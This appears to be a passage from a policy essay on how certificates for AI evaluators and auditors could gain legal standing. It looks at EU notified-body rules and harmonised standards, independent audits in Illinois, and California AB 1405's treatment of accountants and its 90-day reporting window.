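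In Europe, a credential would mostly take effect through its holder's employer. A body applying for notified status has to show that its staff know the relevant technology, and personal certificates could be part of the evidence. The act also presumes that an applicant meets its requirements if it satisfies the relevant harmonised standards, which are technical standards the EU has formally adopted for the purpose. If one of those standards included a type of personal certification, that certification would gain legal weight throughout the EU. Under the code of practice, a developer could cite a credential as evidence that an evaluator is adequately qualified, and the AI Office could encourage this by saying which credentials it finds convincing. The Commission could do the same when it appoints its own experts, though it would be unwise to prefer a new certificate to a strong record of published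 evaluations.

The audits in Illinois must be independent, so a credential could also help auditors there if the issuing body checked its members' financial interests. A certificate that covered only technical skill would not be evidence of independence.

The accountants' clause in AB 1405 is the most generous form of recognition. California accepts the profession's own rules in place of several of the state's, and lets the profession's regulator investigate. AI evaluators could ask for the same treatment one day, but the clause works because accountants have a state licence, a detailed code and a board that can take the licence away. An evaluators' body that had never disciplined anyone would be asking the legislature to trust an untested procedure, so it would do better to ask first for its certificate to count as evidence, with the state free to disagree.

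If a law relies on a private credential, the agency enforcing it needs to know when somebody loses that credential. AB 1405 gives a registered firm 90 days to report a material change, so if a professional body expelled an auditor, her firm could advertise her certificate on the state's website for almost three months. The professional body should tell the agency directly on the day it expels someone.
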